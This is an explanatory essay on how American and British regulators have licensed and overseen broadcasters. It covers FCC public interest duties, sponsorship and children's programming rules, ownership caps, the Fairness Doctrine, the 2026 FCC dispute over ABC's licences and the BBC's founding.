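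In the television renewals of 2004 to 2007, the FCC received 224 challenges against 213 of the 1,772 stations that applied. By 2011, 45 challenges were still undecided, and the FCC had rejected all the others without a hearing. In radio, it partly upheld ten challenges and fined the stations, but renewed their licences. A Georgetown University study of the television cases found that the FCC took an average of 568 days to decide. Where challengers complained about a lack of local programming, it typically answered that they had not shown bad faith in the station's editorial choices, which is very hard to show from outside a station.

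The FCC even renewed the licence of a radio station that had hardly broadcast. WZFM, in Narrows, Virginia, had carried no programmes for a year, and under federal law a station that transmits nothing for twelve consecutive months loses its licence. After the FCC's staff refused renewal in 2004, an executive of the parent company explained that he had switched on the transmitter ten times between 1996 and 2003 and spoken for about fifteen minutes. He had given the station's name, described the view from the mountain and sometimes told jokes. The staff reversed their decision without discussing in their notice whether the station had served anyone.

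### When the duty did change programmes

People who worked in newsrooms before the 1980s often remember the duty as a real influence. Lee Giles, a former news director in Indianapolis, told the FCC's researchers that it had "permeated all of what we were doing". Steve Schwaid, a television news executive in Atlanta, said that ascertainment lunches had given him ideas for stories, and that newsrooms had since lost touch with their communities. Some companies treated a news department as an obligation that came with the licence and did not expect it to make a profit. These are journalists' memories of their own careers, and stations had other reasons to cover news, such as prestige. But these accounts suggest that a general duty can affect how a profession sees its work, even if the regulator hardly ever punishes anyone.

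Stations also responded to direct threats. KIEV improved its programmes when it faced a hearing, but only for a while. Before its hearing in 1967, WLBT replaced its manager, hired black announcers and began broadcasting services from black churches.

In the 1930s and 1940s, broadcasters knew that Congress or the FCC might still take frequencies away from them, and the networks carried many civic programmes without sponsors. NBC launched the best known, *America's Town Meeting of the Air*, in 1935. Audience members questioned the speakers. When two companies competed for a licence in Schenectady, New York, in 1940, one promised a local version for an hour every Tuesday evening. The other company won the licence and did not keep its own promises.

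The threat of regulation was only one reason for these programmes. The networks also had hours they could not sell, and discussions were a cheap way to fill them. The FCC complained in the Blue Book that sponsored programmes were pushing unsponsored ones out of the evening, and that some stations improved their figures by airing unsponsored programmes after 11 p.m. or before dawn. Those stations were clearly paying attention to what the commission measured, but they met the requirement at the hours when it cost them least.

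### From a duty to a fee

By the 1990s, many people who studied the system had given up on it. Krattenmaker and Powe concluded in *Regulating Broadcast Programming* (1994) that the regulation of broadcast content "has failed miserably, and will continue to fail". One alternative was to charge stations for their frequencies, as a committee of the 1925 radio conference had suggested. Fowler revived the idea in his 1982 article with Daniel Brenner. Stations would pay either a share of their profits or a flat fee based on their spectrum use. Part of the money would support public broadcasting, because even Fowler accepted that the market might not supply some worthwhile programmes. He predicted that many broadcasters would prefer the existing rules to paying.

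Some opponents of charging stations a fee for their frequencies argued that stations already invested in local news and should not have to pay as well. Michael Copps, an FCC commissioner who wanted stronger public interest rules, objected for a different reason, comparing the fee to buying one's way out of military service. The White House proposed such a fee in every budget from 2006 onwards, but by 2011 stations still paid no rent for their frequencies.

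Henry Geller was among those who changed their minds. He had supported the public interest rules for decades and had seen from the inside how the FCC used them in the WLBT case. In a 1970s article, Geller noted that the FCC could easily turn down an applicant that offered no local programmes, but that judging whether a station's programmes as a whole had served the public was much harder. He later came to think the FCC could not avoid this problem, because a vague duty was unenforceable and a precise one raised First Amendment difficulties. He also thought a commercial station under heavy competition would do as little as it could to serve the public. He preferred to let such stations broadcast what they liked in return for a fee, and to give the money to organizations that wanted to make children's and public affairs programmes.

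Norman Ornstein, a political scientist, co-chaired the advisory committee that proposed new public interest guidelines for digital television in 1998. He too came to favour a fee to fund public media, because he expected that any guidelines strong enough to matter would be weakened before they took effect.

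## Did specific, measurable rules work better?

Geller and Ornstein had lost faith in a duty that was too vague to enforce, but some other broadcasting rules were much more precise. A viewer with a stopwatch could check how many minutes of advertising a station carried, and an official with a list of licences could count how many stations a company owned. Such rules worked best when outsiders could see a breach and when the company wanted something from the government, such as a valuable licence or approval for a merger, though even rules that were easy to check could still be repealed.

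### Naming the sponsor

Since 1927, American stations have had to say when someone has paid for what they broadcast. The Radio Act covered anything for which a station received "service, money, or any other valuable consideration", directly or indirectly. The station had to announce who had paid for the material or supplied it when it aired. Congress hardly debated the clause. A 2016 law review article, *The FCC's Abandonment of Sponsorship Identification Regulation*, mentions one critic, Representative Emanuel Celler of New York, who wanted stations to call such material "advertising".

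The rule does not limit what a sponsor can buy. A station has to name the sponsor only once, even in a half-hour programme, unless the broadcast is political. An ordinary commercial needs no announcement, because the advertiser is obvious.

The payola scandal of the late 1950s exposed a gap in the law, which covered payments to stations but not the payments record companies were making to disc jockeys. In 1960 Congress extended the disclosure duty to the employees who chose what went on the air, according to Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation. Anyone who makes or takes such a payment must disclose it before the broadcast. The FCC lists the maximum penalty for concealing it as a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Stations must also use "reasonable diligence" to find out about payments. Payola remained legal if the station announced it.

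A House committee wrote 27 examples to show what stations had to disclose, and the FCC added nine more in 1963. If a carmaker lends a car for a television detective to chase a villain in, the station doesn't have to mention the loan, but it must name the carmaker if a character remarks on how fast that make of car is.

Sponsors could still conceal who they were. In 1963 a Kentucky television station, WHAS, broadcast a half-hour attack on A. B. Chandler, a candidate for governor. An advertising agency first told the station that the sponsor was Business Friends for Breathitt, a group supporting Chandler's opponent, but then had it name the Committee for Good Government. The FCC fined WHAS $1,000, but in 1967 an appeals court held that the station could name either the apparent sponsor or the true one. The FCC rewrote its rule in 1975 to require stations to name the true sponsor. Yet in 1979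 the FCC let stations name a citizens' group as the sponsor of messages against a proposed county utility agency, even though the power company Consolidated Edison had provided much of the money. The group had assured the stations that it controlled the content.

Viewers are even less likely to notice a video news release, a ready-made report that a company gives to newsrooms, sometimes with an actor playing the reporter. In June 2006 KMSP, a Fox-owned station in Minneapolis, used one from General Motors in a news item about convertibles. TV Tech's *Fox Station Fined $4,000 for Omission of Sponsorship ID* quotes the FCC's description of about 12 shots of three General Motors models and none of other cars. Fox replied that nobody had paid the station and that the tape was like a press release.

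In March 2011, the FCC fined KMSP $4,000 for airing a video news release almost five years earlier. It relied on one of its examples from 1963, in which a bus company gives a station a free film. Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Fines Two TV Stations $4000 for Airing Video News Releases* (2011) explains that the station must identify the company if its name appears more prominently than the subject requires, because the station has then implicitly agreed to give it publicity. Campaigners had complained about similar broadcasts by 137 other stations, and told MPR News that the FCC had acted on only seven of their complaints.

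The FCC had trouble proving violations because a viewer cannot see a secret payment, and written evidence of a deal is hard to get. It opened 369 sponsorship cases from 2000 to 2011 and took enforcement action in 22, according to GAO's *Broadcast and Cable Television* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office. Those cases took between ten months and more than five years. When the FCC dropped a case, it usually did not tell the station, so nobody learned whether the broadcast had been acceptable. But broadcasters told GAO that they routinely checked programmes for sponsored material and found the rule manageable. The rule probably works fairly well for companies that mean to obey it but badly against deliberate concealment.

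Some later penalties were much larger. In 2017 the FCC proposed to fine Sinclair, a large owner of television stations, $13,376,200 over unlabelled sponsored reports about a cancer institute. Sinclair settled that case and others for $48 million in 2020. Cumulus, a radio company, agreed to pay $540,000 in 2016, and the FCC fined it another $233,000 in 2021 (Venta, 2021, *Cumulus Media Fined $233,000 For Sponsorship Identification Violations*).

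The most recent large case ended in a milder settlement. The FCC had investigated whether iHeartMedia, the largest American radio owner, gave musicians extra airplay in return for performing at its events. In July 2026 the company agreed to appoint a compliance officer and publish new disclosures, but it paid no fine and admitted no violation (Radio Ink, *iHeartMedia Settles FCC Payola Probe Over Free Artist Sets*). A month earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled 8 to 1 that a company can refuse to pay an FCC fine and insist on a jury trial before the government collects it (Coats, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*). The prospect of a trial may now make a $4,000 fine hardly worth pursuing.

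### Three hours a week for children

The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC to consider at licence renewal whether a station had served children's educational needs. This requirement was almost as vague as the public interest standard. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, a campaign group, examined renewal filings and found that some stations had listed cartoons such as *The Jetsons* and *G.I. Joe* as educational.

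In 1996 the FCC added a numerical standard for children's television. Its staff could approve the children's programming part of a station's licence renewal if the station averaged three hours a week of "core" programmes. A core programme had to have educating children as a significant purpose, run for at least half an hour, and have a regular weekly slot between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Stations had to label these programmes on the air and report them every quarter. The FCC staff's 2011 review describes children's television as one of two broad exceptions to the deregulation of the 1980s.

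Stations generally met the target but did little more. In a 2008 study for the advocacy group Children Now, Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos found that 59 per cent of stations provided only the minimum three hours, and very few provided more than four. They rated 13 per cent of the programmes highly educational, 63 per cent moderately so and 23 per cent minimally so. This was an improvement on letting stations count *The Jetsons* as educational, but the rule gave them no reason to aim above the middle category.

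Stations could also choose which children to serve. Programmes for viewers aged 16 and under counted towards the three hours, while the Act's advertising limits covered only programmes for children aged 12 and under. In the 2010s, several networks filled their Saturday mornings with wildlife and travel programmes for teenagers, which met the educational guideline but were exempt from the advertising limits.

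The largest penalty came from a case that was easy to prove, because the evidence was on the air and in the company's own reports. Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, had counted a soap opera about twin girls who swap identities as core programming on 24 stations. The United Church of Christ, which had fought the WLBT case, objected to some of the license renewals. In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million. It needed the FCC's approval for a takeover worth more than $12 billion, so the company and its buyers had a strong reason to settle quickly.

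The FCC relaxed the guideline in 2019, arguing that children now had many other things to watch on cable and online. It kept the total at 156 hours a year, an average of three hours a week. But up to 52 of those hours could now be specials or short items without a weekly slot. Stations could move some of the rest to a secondary channel, and had to report only once a year.

### Limits on advertising minutes

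Minutes of advertising are easier to measure than educational value. The 1990 Act limits commercials in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, on cable as well as broadcast television. In 2004 the owner of Nickelodeon, a cable channel, paid $1 million after exceeding the limit nearly 600 times in about a year.

A toy company can get round the limit by making the programme itself about the toy. The FCC therefore counts a whole programme as advertising if a commercial for a linked product runs during it. In 2024 it fined Sinclair about $2.65 million because commercials for Hot Wheels toy cars ran during a Hot Wheels cartoon. Sinclair could legally have shown the same cartoon with commercials for something else, though the cartoon would still have promoted the cars.

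Outside children's television, the strictest American limits on advertising were voluntary. The NAB's code allowed network stations 9.5 minutes of commercials and other non-programme material in each hour of prime time. In 1963 the FCC proposed to make the code's limits binding. It gave up early the next year, and the House of Representatives voted 317 to 43 to forbid it from trying again. In the 1970s the FCC merely looked more closely at radio stations that planned more than 18 minutes of commercials an hour and television stations that planned more than 16. It dropped the radio threshold in 1981 and the television threshold in 1984.

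Stations had a financial reason to support the NAB's code. In Anderson and Coate's model, broadcasters can profit by keeping advertising scarce. The Justice Department sued the NAB in 1979, arguing that the code's limits on advertising kept the price of airtime high. The NAB abandoned the code after losing part of the case in 1982. The limits had benefited viewers, but they may also have been an illegal agreement among competitors.

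### Limits on ownership

Officials can enforce ownership limits without judging programmes. Until 1996 a company could generally own no more than 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationally, and no more than four in one market. The Telecommunications Act removed the national limit for radio and raised the local limit to between five and eight stations, depending on market size.

Radio companies immediately began to merge. In 1996 no company owned as many as 65 stations. By March 2002 Clear Channel (now iHeartMedia) owned more than 1,100. The FCC found that the number of owners fell by about a third over those six years, while the number of commercial stations rose by about 5 per cent. The old limits had clearly kept companies from buying more stations, whatever their effect on programmes.

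That effect was more complicated than opponents of the mergers expected. The economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found in 2001 that mergers had increased the variety of radio formats, as Steiner's reasoning would predict. But two stations with different formats can share a newsroom, or have no newsroom at all.

Congress limited television ownership by audience. From 2004, a company's stations could reach no more than 39 per cent of the country's television households. But the FCC counted only half of the households reached by a station in the UHF band, the higher of television's two frequency ranges. This discount made sense when UHF reception was poor. After the switch to digital television in 2009, UHF was no longer inferior, and the discount mainly helped companies own more stations. Companies also made agreements to run stations that someone else officially owned.

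By 2016 five companies controlled 37 per cent of local television stations, according to *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant* (Andrews, 2019). Andrews describes a study by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain of a group of stations that Sinclair bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these stations increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, mostly by cutting coverage of local politics, and their language moved to the right. They gained no viewers, so Sinclair does not seem to have been responding to demand. Andrews writes that they lost some, but the estimated loss after the purchase was too small to distinguish from zero.

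A later study, *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024), examined 216 station purchases by the three largest owners and found that Sinclair was not typical. It compared each station before and after its purchase, using stations that had not been bought to account for general trends.

| Buyer | Purchases | Local coverage | Advertising time in local news | News audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
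| Sinclair | 63 | Fell by about 10% | Rose by 6.4% | No clear change |
| Nexstar | 78 | Rose by a similar amount | Rose by 4.3% | Rose |
| Gray | 75 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Sinclair and Nexstar stations ran almost one extra commercial in each half-hour of news. Viewers hardly reacted, which is further evidence against Hoover's and Fowler's hope that audiences would discipline stations. Martin and colleagues also found no effect on how much people knew about their members of Congress, probably because a purchase usually changed only one of several news stations in a market. They therefore recommend keeping the ownership limits within each market. One of those limits barred a company from owning two of a market's four most popular stations, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2025.

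The FCC repealed the national limit too. In August 2026 it voted to judge large mergers case by case, replacing a number that anyone could check with another judgement about the public interest. In the Federal Register (2026), the FCC predicts that repeal will help stations serve their communities better. The research supports that prediction for Nexstar and contradicts it for Sinclair. Opponents question whether the FCC can remove the 39 per cent limit, because Congress chose that figure, and Winslow (2026), in *FCC Votes to Modify TV Station Ownership Caps*, expected legal challenges.

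### ITV's bargain

Britain gave its commercial broadcasters a much more valuable privilege and attached detailed duties to it. When the commercial channel ITV opened in 1955, a public authority owned the transmitters and appointed companies to provide the programmes for each region. These companies had no competition for television advertising because the BBC carried none. In return, the authority required news, regional, religious and children's programmes. It approved schedules in advance and could replace a company when its contract ended. In 1980 it replaced two, Southern and Westward.

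The tax system also encouraged spending on programmes. From 1974, the government took about two-thirds of each ITV company's profits above a certain level through a special levy. An extra pound spent on programmes reduced the levy by about 67 pence, so it cost the company about 33 pence before other taxes. The companies could therefore make expensive documentaries and dramas at little cost to their shareholders.

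The Broadcasting Act 1990 replaced this arrangement with an auction. A new regulator first checked each applicant's programme plans, and the highest bidder among those that passed normally won. In 1991 Carlton won weekday television in London against rival bidders with a bid of £43 million a year, while Central, which had no rival, kept the Midlands for £2,000. The winners still had quotas, including ten hours a week of children's programmes, but the regulator no longer approved their schedules in advance. They now paid a fixed sum and a share of their revenue instead of a levy on profits, so spending more on programmes no longer reduced what they owed for the licence.

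Satellite, cable and new terrestrial channels then took away viewers and advertisers. ITV's share of viewing fell from more than 40 per cent in 1990 to about 20 per cent in 2006. Children's programmes suffered most. The Communications Act 2003 removed their quota, and ITV closed its children's production unit in 2006. Restrictions announced that year on advertising junk food to children made the programmes even less profitable.

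Regional programmes lasted longer because Ofcom, the regulator since 2003, could still require them. But ITV could now credibly threaten to hand back its licences. In 2009, with advertising revenue falling, Ofcom accepted that the duties would soon cost more than the licences were worth. It let ITV merge many of its regional news services and cut other regional programmes in England to 15 minutes a week.

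A licence still gives ITV reserved capacity on terrestrial television and a place near the top of the on-screen programme guide. ITV accepted ten-year renewals starting in 2015 and 2025, which require it to provide national and regional news. For the 2015 renewal, Ofcom set the payment at only £10,000 a year for each regional licence. Parliament gave Ofcom new powers over children's programmes in 2017, but by then the licences were probably worth too little to support anything like the old ten hours a week.

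## Has the power to license been used to punish speech?

The more a licence is worth, the more a broadcaster will do to keep it. British regulators used that leverage to get ITV to broadcast regional news and children's programmes, but an official can also use it to discourage programmes that criticize the government. Officials of both parties in the United States have tried this. They have seldom needed to take a licence away, because a threat or a long, expensive review can be enough to change what a station broadcasts.

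### From the editorial ban to the Fairness Doctrine

In the late 1930s WAAB, a Boston radio station, broadcast editorials that backed political candidates and took sides on public issues. A rival company, Mayflower Broadcasting, applied for its frequency, so the FCC had to decide whether WAAB should keep it. In January 1941 the commission renewed WAAB's licence, but stressed that the station had stopped its editorials and promised not to resume them. "The broadcaster cannot be an advocate", it wrote. Stations understood the decision as a ban on editorials.

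The FCC reversed itself in 1949 and allowed stations to express opinions, subject to what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. A station had to give a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them. It did not have to give each side the same number of minutes, and it could choose the speakers and the format. A separate equal-time rule, which Congress wrote into the 1927 Act, covers candidates for office. A station that gives one candidate airtime must offer comparable time to the others, though news programmes are now exempt.

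In the 1960s the FCC made the doctrine more expensive to obey. It ruled in 1963 that if a sponsor had paid to present one side of an issue and nobody would pay to present the other, the station had to give the other side free time. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's character during a discussion of a public issue also had to notify that person and offer time to reply.

### Red Lion and the scarcity argument

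WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, charged the evangelist Billy James Hargis $7.50 for 15 minutes of airtime. In a November 1964 programme, Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate that year. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station sent him its price list, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he could pay.

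The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. Justice Byron White reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to refuse some of them. Those it refused had as much right to free speech as those it licensed. A licence therefore gave its holder no constitutional right to monopolize a frequency, and the government could require the holder to share it. White held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. Stations had warned that they would avoid controversy rather than give away airtime. White thought this unlikely but said the Court could reconsider if it happened.

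The scarcity argument had a weakness even then, because the country had several times as many broadcasting stations as daily newspapers, and most cities had only one newspaper owner. Yet in 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. The best explanation for treating broadcasters and newspapers differently is that the government chooses who may broadcast but not who may print. That is a reason to make sure licence holders do not silence everyone else, but it is also a reason for caution, since broadcasters need the government's permission to operate.

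### The campaign against conservative radio

The Supreme Court did not know that Cook had been working with the Democratic National Committee. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, revealed the connection in 1975. In his 2020 book *The Radio Right*, the historian Paul Matzko describes it as part of a longer campaign.

By the early 1960s, hundreds of small stations were selling time to conservative preachers and commentators who attacked President Kennedy's policies. In December 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum on how to counter the radical right. They suggested tax investigations and proposed that the FCC encourage stations to give opponents free airtime. In 1963 a committee with White House support used the fairness doctrine to demand airtime from stations that had carried attacks on the treaty banning most nuclear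 tests. The Democratic National Committee then paid for a similar effort in the 1964 election, which helped supporters monitor programmes and write to stations. It produced 1,035 letters and 1,678 hours of free airtime.

The campaign had another aim besides free airtime. Bill Ruder, a former Kennedy official whose public relations firm worked on the campaign, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. A station that earned $7.50 from a programme could lose money by answering a single complaint, even if it had done nothing wrong. Matzko argues that many stations dropped the programmes for this reason. It is hard to say how many, because some of the broadcasters also lost donors after Goldwater's defeat.

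One case did end in the loss of a licence, when the FCC closed down a station in Media, Pennsylvania, owned by a seminary that Carl McIntire headed. McIntire was one of the most widely heard of these preachers. The FCC's own examiner had recommended renewal, but the commission overruled him, citing breaches of the Fairness Doctrine and the owners' misleading promises about programmes. Only the second ground had the support of a majority of the appeals court judges.

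The historian Allison Perlman replies that the doctrine also helped civil rights and other groups get airtime. In May 1963, after the mayor of Jackson, Mississippi, denounced civil rights protests on television, the NAACP's Medgar Evers used the FCC's rules to obtain 17 minutes on WLBT to answer him. Few black Mississippians had ever appeared on the station to speak for themselves. Four years later, a lawyer named John Banzhaf persuaded the FCC that cigarette commercials raised a controversial issue, and stations had to broadcast antismoking messages for free.

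These accounts are compatible. Evers and the Democratic National Committee relied on the same rules within about eighteen months of each other. Anyone could complain, and the doctrine provided no way to tell whether they wanted to be heard or wanted a programme taken off the air.

Republicans also saw that licences could be used against the press. In September 1972, during the Watergate investigation, President Nixon said on a White House tape that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its television stations needed to renew their licences. Within months, groups that included some of his political supporters had challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. Nobody has shown that the White House organized the challenges. The Post kept both licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending them had cost more than $1 million.

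### The end of the doctrine

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the Fairness Doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, and that growth in the number of stations and channels had weakened the scarcity argument. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill in June 1987. That August the commission abandoned the doctrine while deciding a complaint about a television station in Syracuse, New York, that had carried advertisements for a nuclear power plant.

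The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that the share of AM stations with news, talk or similar formats rose from about 7 per cent in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995. This fits the claim that the doctrine had suppressed discussion but doesn't prove it, because FM had taken AM's music audience and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Much of the new talk was one-sided, as the doctrine's supporters had feared.

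The repeal did not affect the equal-time rule or the public interest standard, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. An FCC chairman could therefore still tell a station that its programmes had put its licence at risk.

### The ABC licences

In September 2025 Brendan Carr, President Trump's FCC chairman, suggested that the agency might act against Disney-owned ABC over comments by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended Kimmel's show for six days. In March 2026 Carr accused broadcasters of distorting news about the war with Iran. He wrote that they must operate in the public interest and "will lose their licenses if they do not", according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026).

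On 23 April Kimmel joked that the president's wife had "the glow of an expectant widow". Two days later an armed man tried to reach the president at a dinner, and on 27 April Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply within a month to renew their licences. The licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031, so the order came 2.5 to 5.2 years early, as ABC (2026) calculated in its later lawsuit.

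The order did not mention Kimmel. Its stated basis was an investigation into possible breaches of the law, including the FCC's ban on employment discrimination. The stations applied on 28 May "under protest". One of them, WABC in New York, wrote to the FCC that the agency had not demanded an early renewal in more than five decades and had never demanded them from a network's stations all at once. TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as ‘Unconstitutional Retaliation’* quotes the letter. Hours before the stations filed, the FCC published a notice on broadcasters' public interest obligations, CNN (2026) reported, and Carr promised "appropriate actions to ensure compliance".

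The inquiry soon extended to programmes. Conservative groups petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal because of ABC's alleged bias, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which opposed the review. On 16 July ABC chose not to broadcast a speech in which Trump repeated his claims of rigged elections. Trump said ABC and NBC should lose their licences for this. On 22 July Carr announced that the FCC would consider ABC's decision when judging whether the stations had served the public interest.

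ABC and Disney sued on 18 August, arguing that the FCC was violating the First Amendment by retaliating against their speech. The government replied that it had called in the licences because it needed more information for the discrimination investigation (Jacobson (2026), *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*). It also argued that only a court of appeals can review the FCC's orders (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*). On 1 October Carr stressed that the FCC had made no decision about the licences and that Disney was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn (2026), *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

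On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the early review, writing, "This is not a close case". She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and concluded that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she also rejected the argument that ABC had to wait for a refusal. She reasoned that losing the licences was such a serious penalty that the review itself could deter a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness" from speaking.

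AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues, though some press reports described it as a ruling that the FCC had violated the First Amendment. The judge granted ABC's request in part and found the company "likely to succeed" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Carr has said that the FCC will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

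### Carr's defence

Carr's case rests partly on the trustee model. Broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people", he said in an interview quoted in Noveck (2026), *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*. Congress wrote that exchange of free airwaves for public service into law, so in Carr's view the FCC has a duty to enforce it. He can cite *Red Lion*'s reasoning and the WLBT case, in which a court condemned the FCC for failing to hold a station to its obligations.

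He also denies that the review was about Kimmel. In a letter to a member of Congress, Carr (2026) wrote that the investigation began in March 2025, more than a year before the widow joke, after reports that Disney had considered race and sex in hiring, promotion and pay. The FCC had requested documents several times and found the answers "deficient, nonresponsive, and disingenuous". It had also called in the licences of another company, Bridge News, a day before it called in ABC's.

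The FCC already had the power to demand the documents it wanted from Disney. The investigation's early start is a fair point, but it does not explain why the agency needed to bring forward eight renewals to get them. AliKhan found that Disney had answered every query. Free Press, a campaign group that opposed the review, pointed to Sinclair, which had paid $100,000 to settle a federal race discrimination case during Carr's chairmanship without facing an early renewal. The comparison is imperfect because that case did not come from the FCC's own investigators. But Carr's decision to add the presidential speech to the review is harder to reconcile with an inquiry into employment.

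Carr's other argument is that Democrats behaved the same way first. His main example is a 2023 petition against the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station, based on what Fox's cable news channel had broadcast. The Biden-era FCC invited public comment on the petition, but in January 2025 the outgoing chairwoman dismissed it, along with complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations. Carr's FCC revived those three complaints within days and left the Fox petition dismissed. The petitioners have since asked a court to make the FCC review their challenge, and the agency denies that it is delaying the review, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*. If Carr is right about the Democrats, that strengthens the case against giving any administration this power.

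### Why a vague duty invites selective use

The FCC has never defined what serving the public interest requires, so a station cannot prove that it has done so in the way it can prove that it carried three hours of children's programmes. Almost any station has done something that an official could describe as a failure. And because the FCC has hardly ever refused a renewal, there are few earlier cases against which to judge whether it is treating one company more harshly than others. An official can therefore choose a broadcaster to put pressure on and then find a failing to justify it. The same could happen with any approval that officials grant at their discretion, including US government control over the release of AI models.

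An official can also pressure a broadcaster without winning the case. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the FCC would have to hold a hearing if it moved to refuse ABC's renewals, and the stations would stay on the air during appeals that could take several years. Meanwhile, the company would face legal costs and uncertainty. ABC's lawyers told the court that the network had already changed its programming under pressure. It put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and its talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the 2026 elections. ABC had an interest in showing harm, and the dispute over *The View* also involved the equal-time rule, but the changes themselves are easy to verify.

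The 1960s campaign fits this explanation well in one respect. Nobody could say in advance how much opposing opinion was "reasonable", so a small station could not be sure that a complaint would fail. But the pressure came mainly from party operatives and private complainants, and the FCC contributed by requiring stations to air replies for free.

The ABC case fits this pattern less well, because the FCC began with a rule against employment discrimination, which is much more specific than the public interest standard. Even a precise rule can evidently be used selectively if the agency can choose whom to investigate and threaten a penalty out of proportion to the breach. TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) argues that the FCC cannot refuse a renewal over employment rules without giving fair notice, and that courts demand even more when speech is at risk. In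 July, the vague public interest standard allowed Carr to bring an editorial decision into the same proceeding.

Officials can also retaliate against news organizations that don't need a broadcast licence, such as CNN, MS NOW and Politico. In October 2026 another judge ruled against the White House for barring their reporters. But the White House could only make their reporting harder, while the FCC could threaten to close ABC's stations in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago.

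The courts protected ABC better than they had protected the small stations of the 1960s. Disney could afford the lawsuit, though in December 2024, under its previous chief executive, it had paid $16 million to settle a Trump lawsuit that many lawyers thought it could win. AliKhan also had unusually good evidence of motive, because Trump and Carr had made their threats in public. In the 1960s the organizers worked through front groups, and their role in the campaign became public only after the Supreme Court had decided *Red Lion*.

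## Did public broadcasters keep to their mission?

A government that pays for a broadcaster can put pressure on it as easily as one that licenses it. The founders of public broadcasters knew this and wrote rules about who should pay, who should set the amount and who should choose the managers. These rules differ widely between countries, so we can compare how well they protected the broadcasters' funding and programmes.

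### How a manufacturers' company became the BBC

The BBC began as a business, the British Broadcasting Company, which Britain's main radio manufacturers formed in October 1922 at the urging of the Post Office. The Post Office licensed all wireless equipment and wanted to avoid the interference its officials had seen in America. Any British set maker could join by buying a share. The company was the only broadcaster, could not sell advertising without permission, and could pay its shareholders no more than 7.5 per cent a year. It received half of the ten-shilling licence fee, plus a royalty on every set its members sold.

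Britain tried a royalty on radio sets, similar to the levy on manufacturers that Sarnoff proposed in America in 1924, but it worked badly. Many listeners avoided the royalty by building their own sets from cheap parts, and many of them didn't buy a licence either. By the end of 1924 the government had dropped the royalty, and the company relied on the licence fee.

In 1926 an official committee under the Earl of Crawford recommended replacing the company with a public corporation that would act as a trustee for the national interest. The British Broadcasting Corporation took over on 1 January 1927, with the same general manager, John Reith. The shareholders got back what they had paid and had little reason to resist, because they wanted programmes mainly to sell receivers, and now somebody else would pay for the programmes. In America, NBC was already selling airtime to national advertisers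 that winter.

The licence fee gave the BBC an income that did not depend on advertisers or on the audience for any particular programme. A royal charter set out its purposes and guaranteed its existence for ten years, so it did not need Parliament's approval every year. A board of part-time governors was supposed to stand between ministers and programme makers.

But the government kept some control over each of these. It set the licence fee, and the Treasury kept a growing share of the proceeds as licence sales grew. The government also chose the governors and decided whether to renew the charter. Until 1928 it barred the BBC from broadcasting on controversial subjects.

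During the General Strike of May 1926, the BBC had already kept its independence partly by doing what ministers wanted. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted the government to take over the BBC, but the cabinet left it alone. The BBC refused airtime to the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, and delayed an appeal for compromise by the Archbishop of Canterbury. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers knew they could trust the BBC "not to be really impartial".

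### Channels without money

American educators lost their campaign for reserved frequencies in 1934, but the FCC later gave them space on new bands. In 1938 it set aside 25 channels for broadcasts to schools, according to museum.tv's *Educational Radio to 1967*. In 1945 it reserved the bottom of the new FM band, from 88 to 92 megahertz, where non-commercial stations still broadcast. The number of educational FM stations grew from 85 in 1952 to 326 at the start of 1968.

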